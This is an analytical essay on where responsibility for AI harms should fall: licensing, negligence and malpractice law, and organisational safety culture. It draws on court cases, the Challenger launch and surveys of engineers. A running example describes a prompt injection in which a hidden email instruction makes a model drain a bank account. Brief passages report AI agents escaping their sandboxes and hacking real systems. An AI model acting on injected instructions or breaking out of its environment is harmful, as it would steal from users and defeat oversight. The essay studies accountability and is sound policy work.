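Daniel Duncan was in charge of the structural engineering. His supervisor, Jack Gillum, was president of the firm and put his professional seal on the drawings. Judge Smith wrote in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) that one of the architects asked Duncan whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said yes without having done the necessary calculations. When a technician at the firm also raised the change, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same". Gillum had sealed a crucial drawing without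 reviewing it or making sure that somebody else had.

They also missed a later chance to find the error. The atrium roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel, but the firm checked only the roof steel and reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's. They appealed, arguing that engineers customarily leave the design of such connections to the steel fabricator, so they weren't responsible for Havens's mistakes. The court disagreed because Missouri law makes an engineer who seals plans responsible for the whole engineering project, whatever the custom, unless he expressly disclaims part of it. Gillum was therefore responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own. The law exempted the fabricator's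 employees from licensing, which the court took as a further reason to hold the licensed engineers responsible.

The court also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because the engineers had already failed in their duty when the faulty design went into the building. Clifford likewise thought his shipowner would have been guilty even if the ship had never sunk.

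Sharma wants a similar rule for AI, under which whoever gives final approval to a product is responsible for all the work in it, from the choice of data to the search for attacks. That person would have a strong reason to check the whole product, but would also carry a heavy burden. A sensible engineer would insist on seeing everyone's work and having the power to stop the launch before approving a model.

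A licence doesn't guarantee careful work, since Duncan and Gillum both had one. Duncan could have found the flaw with calculations that structural engineers know how to do, but Mara has no comparable calculation for whether a language model will obey a hidden instruction. She can try many attacks and report how often they succeed, but her seal would give less assurance than a structural engineer's.

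### Earlier attempts to license software engineers

Computer scientists raised much the same difficulty when Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The state's board asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help design an exam. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that the board told an ACM panel that it wanted licences to assure public safety. The panel concluded that nobody knew how to write an exam that would do this, because software had no equivalent of building codes.

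In May 1999, ACM's governing council declared licensing premature. In June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society, which it thought had come too close to promoting licences. According to Communications of the ACM, the council worried that people would take a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce reliable software.

The task force on safety-critical software had more practical objections. Software engineers would have had to pass a general exam that included fluid mechanics and thermodynamics before taking one in their own subject. The examiners typically took three years to update an exam, and used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had gone to court over subjective grading. Above all, as Communications of the ACM reported, almost everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government,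 and so would have been exempt. The Texas licence had the same gap, because it applied to consultants and not to the staff of companies making dangerous products. Teachers at Rice University later wrote in Communications of the ACM that licensing was "basically invisible" in the Texas software industry.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) introduced a national exam in software engineering in 2013. It gave the exam five times, to a total of 81 candidates, and announced that it would end after April 2019. In April 2017, 15 people took it for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Aaron Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, partly blamed the general exam, saying many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it. Tim Miller of NCEES said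 it was hard to get people to take an exam when the state boards weren't regulating their profession.

Miller's explanation seems more important. Few people will study for an exam they don't need to pass, so the failure of an optional licence is weak evidence of how a compulsory one would do. Sharma's plan would also avoid some of the old problems, since a federal AI licence could have its own exam and cover company employees.

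Licensing wouldn't settle whether engineers know enough about making AI safe for an exam to test it. The legal scholar Bryan Choi is sceptical, because the field is young and lacks agreed standards. Sharma thinks those are reasons to start, since licensing would force the field to mature. Some members of ACM's panel hoped for the same effect in 1999, but ACM's council decided that the possible harm from licensing outweighed any good.

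### Closed shops, weak boards and slow standards

Sharma accepts that members of a profession often use licences to keep competitors out. Cosmetologists in the United States need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Doctors have used their control of licensing boards to limit the number of doctors. She replies that even harsh critics accept some licensing where customers can't judge the quality of a service, as they usually can't with AI. She also considers the evidence against licensing thin. To prevent abuse, she would give half the board's seats to people who don't practise AI engineering, and have the Federal Trade Commission enforce competition law against the board.

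Warden doubts that anyone could control entry to the profession. The United States has about two million software engineers, roughly ten times as many as civil engineers, and many are self-taught. This is a serious problem for a licence covering everyone who adds an AI model to an app, but a less serious one for a licence covering only the people who train the largest models, because there are far fewer of them.

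A licensing board may also fail to punish members of its own profession. Sharma acknowledges that state medical boards lack money and staff, and that the public often finds their discipline slow, secretive and lenient. She proposes funding the AI board properly, opening its proceedings, and perhaps giving enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission, as the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces accounting standards. These changes might make decisions tougher, but I doubt they would make them fast enough. Missouri's board filed its complaint against Duncan and Gillum two and a half years after the collapse, and the appeal court ruled in 1988. An AI company might replace a model several times before a case like that ended.

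Standards could fall behind in the same way. Sharma argues that engineers would update them faster than legislators or regulators could. A regulation can require red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but it can't easily define good red-teaming, because the answer keeps changing. She warns that medical standards went out of date when state legislatures wrote them into statutes, and she wants Congress to avoid doing the same with AI. But engineers could be faster than a legislature and still be too slow, since the psychiatric manual she admires took six years. Her suggestion that standards could begin as crude rules against the worst practices is more promising, because a board could write a few of those quickly and add to them after each new attack.

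### Work that moves abroad

In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of Sharma's idea but wasn't sure it was feasible. Some of his readers objected that anyone can download a model made in another country, and that restricting research at home only moves it elsewhere. Sharma prefers a federal licence to state ones because AI's reach has no boundaries, but by that reasoning a national licence also covers too small an area.

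Warden answers that even if software is global, companies earn their revenue in particular places. Governments and other large customers could demand safety standards from their suppliers, wherever the engineers live. A licensing law could use the same leverage by requiring a licensed engineer's approval for every AI product sold in the United States. Foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to comply. The law still wouldn't apply to a model that a foreign company trained and used in its own country.

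Warden would start with voluntary accreditation, perhaps through ACM, and a norm that every software project has one named owner who can veto decisions that affect safety. Executives could still fire the owner, but Warden thinks later lawsuits against the company would be more likely to succeed if the owner had objected in writing and cited a widely recognised code of ethics.

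## The view that negligence law should define the duty

A customer could sue over Mara's email model without waiting for a licensing board. American law already requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, and supporters of this view would let judges and juries decide, case by case, what reasonable care means for an AI engineer. Bryan Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) argues that courts can start doing this without new legislation. Choi prefers negligence to rules about a model's size or features because it focuses on the people who build the model. He thinks rules about the technology let engineers distance themselves from the harm.

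### What a customer would have to prove

Suppose a thief hides an instruction in an email and uses it to empty a customer's bank account. To win a negligence case against Mara, the customer would have to show that four things are each more likely than not: she owed a duty of care, she breached it, the breach caused the loss, and the loss is a kind of harm the courts compensate.

Duty is usually the easiest element of negligence to prove, because modern courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. It is harder to prove when someone else causes the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company wants the case dismissed, arguing that it could not have foreseen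 the shooting and had no duty to warn anyone. Mara would have more trouble with that defence, since researchers had published the attack on email models before she launched her own model.

To decide whether an engineer breached the duty, a jury would compare her with a reasonably prudent person doing the same work. Choi thinks the law would expect every AI modeller, from hobbyist to paid expert, to know what a prudent modeller knows. Ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse, but nobody would have to use research that is not yet established in practice. Depending on the job, a jury might expect someone who trains models to know as much as a person with a doctorate in machine learning, and someone who cleans data to know only as much as a high school or college graduate.

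Rosen's argument about blame has little force in negligence law. He asked whether Mara's ignorance was her own fault, and then whether the cause of that ignorance was her fault too. A jury doesn't need to answer either question. If a prudent engineer would have known about hidden instructions, Mara was negligent not to test for them, even if her ignorance was innocent.

The customer must also show that the theft would not have happened if Mara had taken care. If the thief's method would have got past a confirmation step anyway, leaving the step out didn't cause the loss. The general kind of harm must also have been reasonably foreseeable, but Mara needn't have foreseen this thief or this email. She could argue that a criminal intervened, but courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. Choi finds a defence based on the model's unpredictability much less persuasive, because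 the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls. Mara's defence would be stronger if another company had retrained the model and changed its behaviour.

Negligence law departs furthest from Clifford in requiring harm. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but no court will find her negligent. Clifford's shipowner would have owed nothing if his ship had arrived, and Mara owes nothing as long as no thief tries the attack. Even the emptied bank account might not be enough harm, because courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, although some allow them. Cases about stolen data have become an exception, and malpractice cases are another, so the customer might do better by arguing that Mara belongs to a profession.

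### Weighing a precaution against the harm

Juries need a way to decide how much care is enough, and the best-known method comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke away from a Manhattan pier, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

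Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

The formula might apply to Mara as follows, with invented figures. Testing the email model for hidden instructions would cost $20,000 of engineers' time. If she skips the test, there is a 5% chance that thieves will exploit the flaw in the first year and steal $2 million. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000,000, or $100,000. This is five times the cost of the test, so skipping it would be negligent under the formula.

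Because no test catches everything, it is fairer to compare the test's cost with the loss it would prevent. If the test lowers the chance of theft from 5% to 1%, it is worth 0.04 × $2,000,000, or $80,000, and Mara should still run it. If a second round of testing would cost $150,000 and lower the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would be worth only $10,000, and she could skip it without being negligent. Unlike a duty to do everything possible, the formula therefore limits how much testing she must do.

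Hand also considered the burden on the worker. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and that the attendant had to go ashore at times. He required the attendant to be on board only during the working hours of daylight, and allowed absences even then if there was an excuse. A court that followed him would be reluctant to require Mara to read security papers every night.

The numbers are hard to find. Hand gave none, relying instead on the crowded wartime harbour, the short January days and the likelihood that crews would be hasty. If the chance of theft were 0.5% instead of 5%, the first test would prevent at most $10,000 of losses, and Mara could reasonably skip it. She can at least try the attack and count how often it works, but nobody has comparable records for a disaster that has never happened. If a model might cause $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100,000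 at odds of one in a million and $100 million at odds of one in a thousand. Experts who disagree that much about the odds will also disagree about almost every precaution, and using the formula won't resolve their disagreement.

### Failing to keep up

Hand had dealt with new safety equipment 15 years earlier, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. A gale came up off New Jersey and each tug lost a barge. The evening before, the weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds, but neither tug received it because the radios on board were broken. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater after the milder morning forecast.

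Working radios cost little and gave warnings twice a day, but the tugs' owner argued that the trade had not generally adopted them. Hand replied that the trade's practice was no defence, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Lawyers often cite the case for the rule that a whole industry can be negligent, but Hand didn't need that rule to decide it. He found no custom either way, because some tugs had radios and some didn't. In that situation, he wrote, a court could say that the owners who thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack." AI companies are more likely to face this narrower rule. If half of them test email models for hidden instructions, the other half can't defend themselves by citing each other's failure to test.

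The radio was also a way of learning about danger. With it, the masters would have learned of the gale in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The nearest equivalent for Mara is the security bulletin she deleted without reading.

In a later case, a court explicitly imposed a duty to keep current. Clarence Borel installed insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969 and went home covered in asbestos dust. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis and then mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before the trial of his suit against the manufacturers. Doctors had been reporting asbestosis in medical journals since the 1920s. During Borel's career, no manufacturer warned the insulation workers or tested the effects of its products on them.

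Judge Wisdom's opinion in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. At a minimum, the manufacturer had to "keep abreast of scientific knowledge, discoveries, and advances", and the court would presume that it knew of them. The manufacturer also had to test its products, doing more research when the danger was greater, and could not wait for others to warn of a danger.

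Reading a study isn't enough without the expertise to judge it. A 1945 survey of workers who insulated navy ships found only three cases of asbestosis and called the job relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes at least that long to show. An expert would have noticed the problem. AI engineers could make a similar mistake by relying on a two-week trial to show that a chatbot doesn't make its users emotionally dependent.

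Borel's widow won on strict liability for failing to warn, not on negligence, although Wisdom wrote that a seller's duty to discover foreseeable dangers matches the care that negligence law requires. The ruling also placed the duty on the manufacturer, so *Borel* would support a claim that Mara's company should have known about the email attack, but it doesn't establish that Mara herself should have. Still, because a company can only keep up with research if its employees do, the ruling gives managers a reason to give her time each week to read.

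### Voluntary standards as evidence

A jury that has never built a language model will want to know what careful engineers do, and one place to look is the voluntary standards that governments and industry groups publish. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that these standards already carry legal force in the United States. They reason that courts look to reasonable practice, not just common practice, so a lawyer could use NIST's AI risk framework to show what a company should have done, even though no law requires anyone to follow it.

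That is plausible, but their main precedent, the tugboat case, gives it only indirect support because Hand was judging a cheap and reliable device, not a published standard. Choi, who is more cautious, thinks useful standards could help prove that a developer was careless, and that following them would be persuasive evidence of care but not automatic proof. He also notes that NIST's framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgment. How definite the existing standards are therefore matters a good deal in court. If a standard requires Mara to manage security risks but doesn't specify which attacks to try, she and the customer's lawyer can both claim that it supports them.

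Kierans and colleagues also recommend keeping thorough records. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that good documentation of safety decisions can reduce an operator's liability. A dated note of which attacks Mara tried and why she stopped would be worth having, but a note that she found a flaw and launched anyway would help the customer.

### Why professional status would make courts more lenient

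Ordinary negligence law already expects more of people with more skill. Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) therefore argues that many people are wrong to assume courts would expect more of AI engineers if they were professionals like doctors. Recognising a profession instead changes who sets the standard.

In an ordinary negligence case, the jury can decide that everyone in a trade was careless, so a defendant cannot win just by showing that others in the trade would have done the same. In a malpractice case, the standard is the care that members of the profession usually take. The jury may decide only whether the defendant departed from that custom, and it usually needs expert witnesses to say what the custom is. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school is enough. A doctor can therefore win by showing that respectable colleagues would have done the same.

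Choi traces this deference to the nature of the work. Patients die and clients lose their cases even when doctors and lawyers do everything right, and jurors are too ready to blame them afterwards. He would extend the deference to any occupation that meets three conditions: the work depends on judgment because the science is uncertain, even competent people sometimes cause serious harm, and society needs the service despite the harm. Degrees, licences and codes of ethics are neither necessary nor sufficient, so a licence of the kind Sharma wants wouldn't by itself decide which standard applied.

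AI modellers meet the first condition only in part. They choose many of a model's settings by trial and error, but much of the work is routine or follows established mathematics. Choi also thinks testing is more orderly for AI than for conventional software, where any of an enormous number of paths through the code may contain an error. A modeller can hold back some data, run the model on it and report an error rate that others can compare. He admits that such measurements can miss deliberate attacks, which are the problem Mara faces. The second condition is easier to meet, because even competent modellers produce systems that sometimes do harm.

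He thought AI failed the third condition in 2024, when people were only beginning to use deep-learning models in everyday life. He compared it to aviation in 1938, when an influential summary of American law classed flying as ultrahazardous, partly because it was neither common nor essential. He concluded that courts should hold AI modellers strictly liable for the time being. Later, they should apply the malpractice standard to work on which experts can't agree and ordinary reasonable care to work on which they can. AI has become common since he wrote, which weakens the case for strict liability on his own test, though it is less clear that people would suffer without AI as they would without doctors.

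In a review of the article for Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, Rebecca Crootof uses OpenAI to show how the choice of standard could affect a case. In March 2023, OpenAI published a list of ways people might misuse its model, along with its attempts to prevent them. A jury applying ordinary negligence law could decide that those risks were foreseeable and the precautions inadequate. Under a professional standard, OpenAI would have a credible defence that it did far more than most similar companies.

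Crootof objects that Choi's conditions rely on vague words such as "substantial", "serious" and "essential". Juries often interpret vague words in negligence cases, but a judge chooses the standard of care, and later judges may follow that choice long after the technology has changed. She also suggests that courts could apply different standards to different parts of the work, as they do when they apply the ordinary care standard to a pharmacist who fills a prescription wrongly.

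Courts' deference to professional custom has limits even in medicine. *The T.J. Hooper*, Go Syfert's list of later cases that cite Hand's opinion, includes *Helling v. Carey* (1974). There, a Washington state court set the standard of care itself and found eye doctors negligent for not testing for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test patients under 40. But judges rarely do this. If courts held AI engineers only to customary care, the duty would be only as demanding as the customs, and engineers in a young field with careless habits could use those habits as a defence.

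### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the company would have to pay if the customer proved that its model caused her loss, even if she couldn't prove that anyone was careless. She wouldn't have to find out what went wrong inside a company and a model that she can't inspect. The company would also have a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, since it would save money whenever they worked. Crootof adds that if AI companies don't pay for the harm they cause, the public does.

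Choi points out that this incentive works only if developers know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. If they don't, strict liability only makes AI more expensive to release, which will appeal mainly to people who think it isn't ready. He also notes that American courts have tended to return from strict liability to negligence, even for manufactured products. Some opponents suggest a compromise in which courts would presume the company was at fault unless it proved otherwise. The customer would then not have to prove fault, and a careful company could still win.

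Neither rule works well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1957 US law that caps the nuclear industry's liability at the amount of insurance it can obtain. Victims can get some money quickly, but the cap doesn't make an accident less severe. If engineers expect the damage to exceed what a court could collect, the threat of a lawsuit will give their employer too little reason to be careful.

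Strict liability would also make Mara's own conduct irrelevant to the verdict. The company would pay the same whether she had read every security bulletin or none. That might lead the company to train her better, but no court would say what an AI engineer ought to know. People who want the law to define a personal duty therefore have a reason to prefer negligence, even if strict liability would compensate more victims.

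### Who pays

Even in a negligence case, Mara would probably not pay much herself. Employers share liability for their employees' careless acts in the course of their work. In *Carroll Towing*, one company had to pay because its harbourmaster had failed to secure the barges properly. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though the broken radios belonged to the tug masters. A customer who has lost $2 million can sue Mara as well, but has little reason to if her employer can afford the whole sum. Employers also often indemnify their staff, covering their legal costs and any damages.

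Choi expects AI companies to insure themselves and defend their engineers against lawsuits. But he says a company might avoid responsibility by hiring independent contractors for jobs such as compiling and cleaning data. These workers could then have more to fear from a lawsuit than the better-paid engineers who train the model. If courts treated AI engineers as professionals, each would probably need malpractice cover, which insurers did not yet sell when Choi wrote in 2024.

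Recent lawsuits mostly target companies. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Gibson (2026), in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, reports that the claims include negligence, product liability and wrongful death. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from November, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments in July and hacked another company's platform. Its seven defendants are all organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. The complaint doesn't rely on negligence and seeks a court order, not damages.

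Plaintiffs do sometimes sue individuals. In 2024, after a 14-year-old in Florida killed himself, his mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both men are engineers, but they had also run the company, so the case is weak evidence of the risk to an employee like Mara. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided how much care the two men owed.

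A lawsuit could still affect Mara even if she paid nothing. The customer's lawyers could question her under oath about the bulletin she deleted, and her employer might fire her for carelessness. But the threat of a lawsuit could also lead the company's lawyers to discourage engineers from writing about hazards, which would make it harder for their colleagues to learn about them.

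## The view that responsibility belongs first to the organisation

When an AI product hurts someone, the company usually pays, and some people think it should also take most of the blame. An engineer's employer sets the deadlines, decides how much testing to pay for and chooses who can delay a launch. If those decisions stay the same, telling engineers to be more careful may not make the product much safer.

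### The problem of many hands

Suppose a thief empties a customer's bank account through the email model, and an investigator traces the causes. The data team had removed hostile emails from the training data because they looked like spam. Mara had tested the model thoroughly, but a colleague retrained it a week later and nobody repeated her tests. A designer who had heard that the tests went well dropped the confirmation step for payments under $500, so the thief made dozens of small payments. The manager who approved the launch had read a summary that covered the tests but not the retraining.

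The theft might have failed if any of these people had acted differently, but each of them did a fairly reasonable job and assumed that the others had too. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing.

Part of the problem is that outsiders often can't find out who did what, and better records would help with that. But even an investigator who knew everything might conclude that nobody at the company knew enough, or controlled enough, to deserve much blame for the theft. Somebody needed to check how the pieces fitted together, and the company hadn't given anyone that job.

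### Accidents without a broken part

Safety scientists often trace accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to how work was organised. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies their findings to AI. Its title refers to AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, and adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which attacked the car industry for blaming crashes on reckless drivers.

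They argue that a system can cause an accident even when every part works as its designers intended, because the danger comes from how the parts interact. Mara's model might reliably follow instructions and the bank's payment service might reliably carry out the model's requests. Each would pass its own tests, but together they would let a stranger's email move money.

Kroll and colleagues also criticise the common practice of estimating risk by multiplying together the odds that each part will fail. Suppose three teams check the email model and each misses a dangerous flaw one time in a hundred. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if the same deadline makes all three skip the same difficult test, they will fail together, and the real figure could be close to one in a hundred. No single team can see this, because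 its own failure rate hasn't changed.

One of their examples is Boeing's 737 MAX-8. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem, telling regulators that the subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker. The version in the MAX-8 differed in important ways that Boeing didn't explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed.

In another example, well-intentioned developers built a model to allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. It estimated how ill people were from how much their healthcare had cost. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but hadn't noticed that their measure of illness would introduce it.

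The healthcare case supports the organisational view less well than the Boeing case. Researchers published the flaw in 2019, and an engineer who keeps up with the field would now know to look for it. Kroll and colleagues also say that people knew about the hazards before most of the disasters they discuss, and that social, political and economic pressures stopped anyone from acting. If they are right, the individuals' knowledge was still worth having, but it needed to reach someone with the power and the will to use it.

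Some proponents of this view are suspicious of asking more of engineers. In their view, many current AI safety methods end up "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers" or to customers. They would prefer senior safety jobs, honest reviews after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", their term for people who find fault with everything.

### The Challenger launch

The best-known example supporting this view is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its booster rockets. On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night at the launch site in Florida. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA in a teleconference that cold rubber might not seal the joints quickly enough. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle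 had flown.

NASA's managers objected that the evidence was thin, since hot gas had also leaked past the seals on one of the warmest flights. One manager said the recommendation appalled him, but that he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Its engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, kept arguing against the launch until a senior executive, Jerald Mason, said it was time for a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had opposed the launch, then joined three other managers in approving it. The engineers had no vote. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

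In a 1991 article, the philosopher Michael Davis blamed Lund for ceasing to judge as an engineer. An engineer's code puts safety first, while a manager may reasonably weigh it against the schedule and the customer's wishes. Lund had his job because he was an engineer. The company needed him to think like one, and nobody else with a vote was doing so.

Davis also answered the complaint that one engineer can't hold out against an employer. He saw the code as an agreement among engineers. Each can refuse an unsafe order more easily if the employer expects any other engineer to refuse it too. When Lund gave way, he made it harder for the next engineer to say no. Sharma's argument for licences works the same way, except that a licensing board would enforce the agreement.

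The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in her 1996 book on the decision. She found that the people involved had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find managers breaking them to keep to the schedule. The joints weren't supposed to let hot gas damage the O-rings at all. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, concluded that the seals had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle kept returning safely, so when they later found worse damage, they had a precedent and a good flight record to justify accepting that too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

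The teleconference also followed NASA's usual practice of requiring engineers to support a recommendation with numbers. Boisjoly's side had a strong suspicion about the cold but little data. So the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it would have been wiser to make the managers prove that it was safe.

Clifford's shipowner also relied on a record of safe voyages, but he avoided looking into his doubts. The shuttle engineers investigated the damage every time and wrote down their reasons. A duty to inquire wouldn't have helped, because they were already inquiring, but by standards that had slipped a little with each flight.

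Davis and Vaughan are partly explaining different things. Davis is right that Lund could probably have stopped the launch that night, since NASA wouldn't have overruled Thiokol. But if he had, *Challenger* would have flown a few days later with the same joints, and another crew might have died on another cold morning. To fix the joints, somebody had to reject the reasoning that people at NASA and Thiokol had accepted since 1981, which would have been much harder for one person than voting against one launch.

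### How much power engineers have

Boisjoly knew about the hazard and reported it to the right people before the launch, which is most of what a personal duty could require of him. He had no say in the decision, so his warning didn't prevent the launch. Studies suggest that many software workers are in a similar position.

For *It's about power*, a 2023 study of software engineers' ethical concerns, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, across five continents. The engineers' worries ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and privacy. They had little trouble noticing problems but more trouble resolving them, because they feared for their livelihoods or because their companies' incentives discouraged it. Widder and colleagues concluded that even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't fix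 what bothered them, and that helping engineers build collective power would do more good than helping them spot more issues.

People whose job is to raise such concerns have similar difficulties. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics, mostly in technology companies. These workers had little formal power, so they relied on persuasion and charm. Product teams cared about launch dates and measurable targets, which ethics work rarely helped them meet. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships the ethics workers depended on. Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk, which the researchers think may be greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds.

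The best figures on how employers respond to ethical concerns come from a 2023 BCS survey of 1,304 IT professionals, reported by Tech Monitor. About 250 of them, or 19%, had met an ethical challenge in the past year while introducing a high-stakes system. Of those, 41% got no support from their organisation and just over a third got informal support, such as a talk with a manager. Thirteen percent said their employer had threatened them with discipline or dismissal if they reported such concerns, which is only about 32 people if the figure refers to the same group, as it seems to. One of them told BCS that their organisation had issued a reprimand "and threatened my job if I did it again." But speaking up sometimes works, as it did for another respondent, whose employer and customers agreed to add controls after a discussion.

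Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. They found that more practitioners now know about the risks, and that companies have made responsible AI work more routine and use more guidelines and software tools for it. But practitioners still often lack training, expertise and support from their organisations. The reviewers are quite critical of the industry, although five of the nine work at Microsoft Research.

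Most of this evidence records what people said about their own workplaces. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants in the United States, and only nine included anyone in Asia. People who feel ignored may also be more willing to talk to a researcher about ethics. The studies are therefore good evidence that many practitioners feel powerless, but weaker evidence of how often warnings fail.

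*Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) is more optimistic about tech workers, arguing that they have power because they are scarce and valuable, and that some have fought uses of technology they found repellent even at the risk of their jobs. This is compatible with Widder's findings, since a company can replace one engineer who objects much more easily than fifty who threaten to resign. But how scarce engineers are depends on the job market, and a duty that only sought-after engineers can safely meet won't protect the public very reliably.

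### Safety culture

Nuclear power is the usual model for organisations that want safety to depend less on individual courage. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, international investigators began to write about safety culture, the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a policy statement on safety culture in 2011, listing nine of its traits.

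Of the nine traits, personal accountability (everyone takes responsibility for safety) and a questioning attitude depend largely on the individual. Most of the rest depend on managers. Leaders must show in their decisions that they care about safety, people must feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and the organisation must find problems promptly and fix them. It must also look for opportunities to learn, so the duty to keep current belongs to the plant as well as to the people who work there.

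The traits depend on one another. In such a culture, Mara would have to speak up about the flaw that lets one attack in fifty through, but her managers would already have made it safe to do so, and somebody would have to answer her. If her company adopted only personal accountability, it would have a convenient way to blame her after an accident.

David Manheim, who researches AI risk and policy, argued in 2023 that AI companies can't simply copy this kind of culture. Safety cultures usually rest on agreement about what the dangers are, and people in AI don't agree. Workers at a nuclear plant are also constantly reminded of the risk and could be hurt in an accident, while most of the harm from AI is rare, lies in the future, or falls on someone else.

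Manheim also pointed out that other industries build their cultures through routines such as checklists and drills, which work for hazards that people meet every day but don't suit many AI hazards. AI companies took many of their habits from universities, where few researchers expect their work to be dangerous, and from start-ups, which value speed. An airline will stop flying if it finds a serious safety problem, but Manheim didn't think AI companies put safety ahead of profit in that way. Such habits are hard to change, especially if a company doesn't hire people who care about safety.

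Some of these reasons have become weaker. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, so companies now have incidents to study and practise for. But they still face commercial pressure, and the people harmed when a model escapes may not be those who built it.

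AI companies have also written little about safety culture in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which risks they test for and how they will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

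Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, because it described making risk awareness part of engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50%.

Scores for what Stelling and colleagues call speak-up culture varied more. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, partly because both let staff report breaches of the framework anonymously. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but included no commitment to protect people from retaliation. Most of the others scored 10% or less. Seven companies also scored 10% or less on whether anyone has the role of challenging management's decisions, the role that Lund gave up.

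These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company might treat critics well without saying so in its framework, or promise to protect them and then fail to. But a written promise at least gives an engineer something to cite when a manager tells her to keep quiet. Companies could also make more of these promises fairly easily. A company that adopted the best governance practice found at any of the twelve would score 75% on governance, whereas the median score was 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because other industries worked out these practices long ago.

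### The Hugging Face incident

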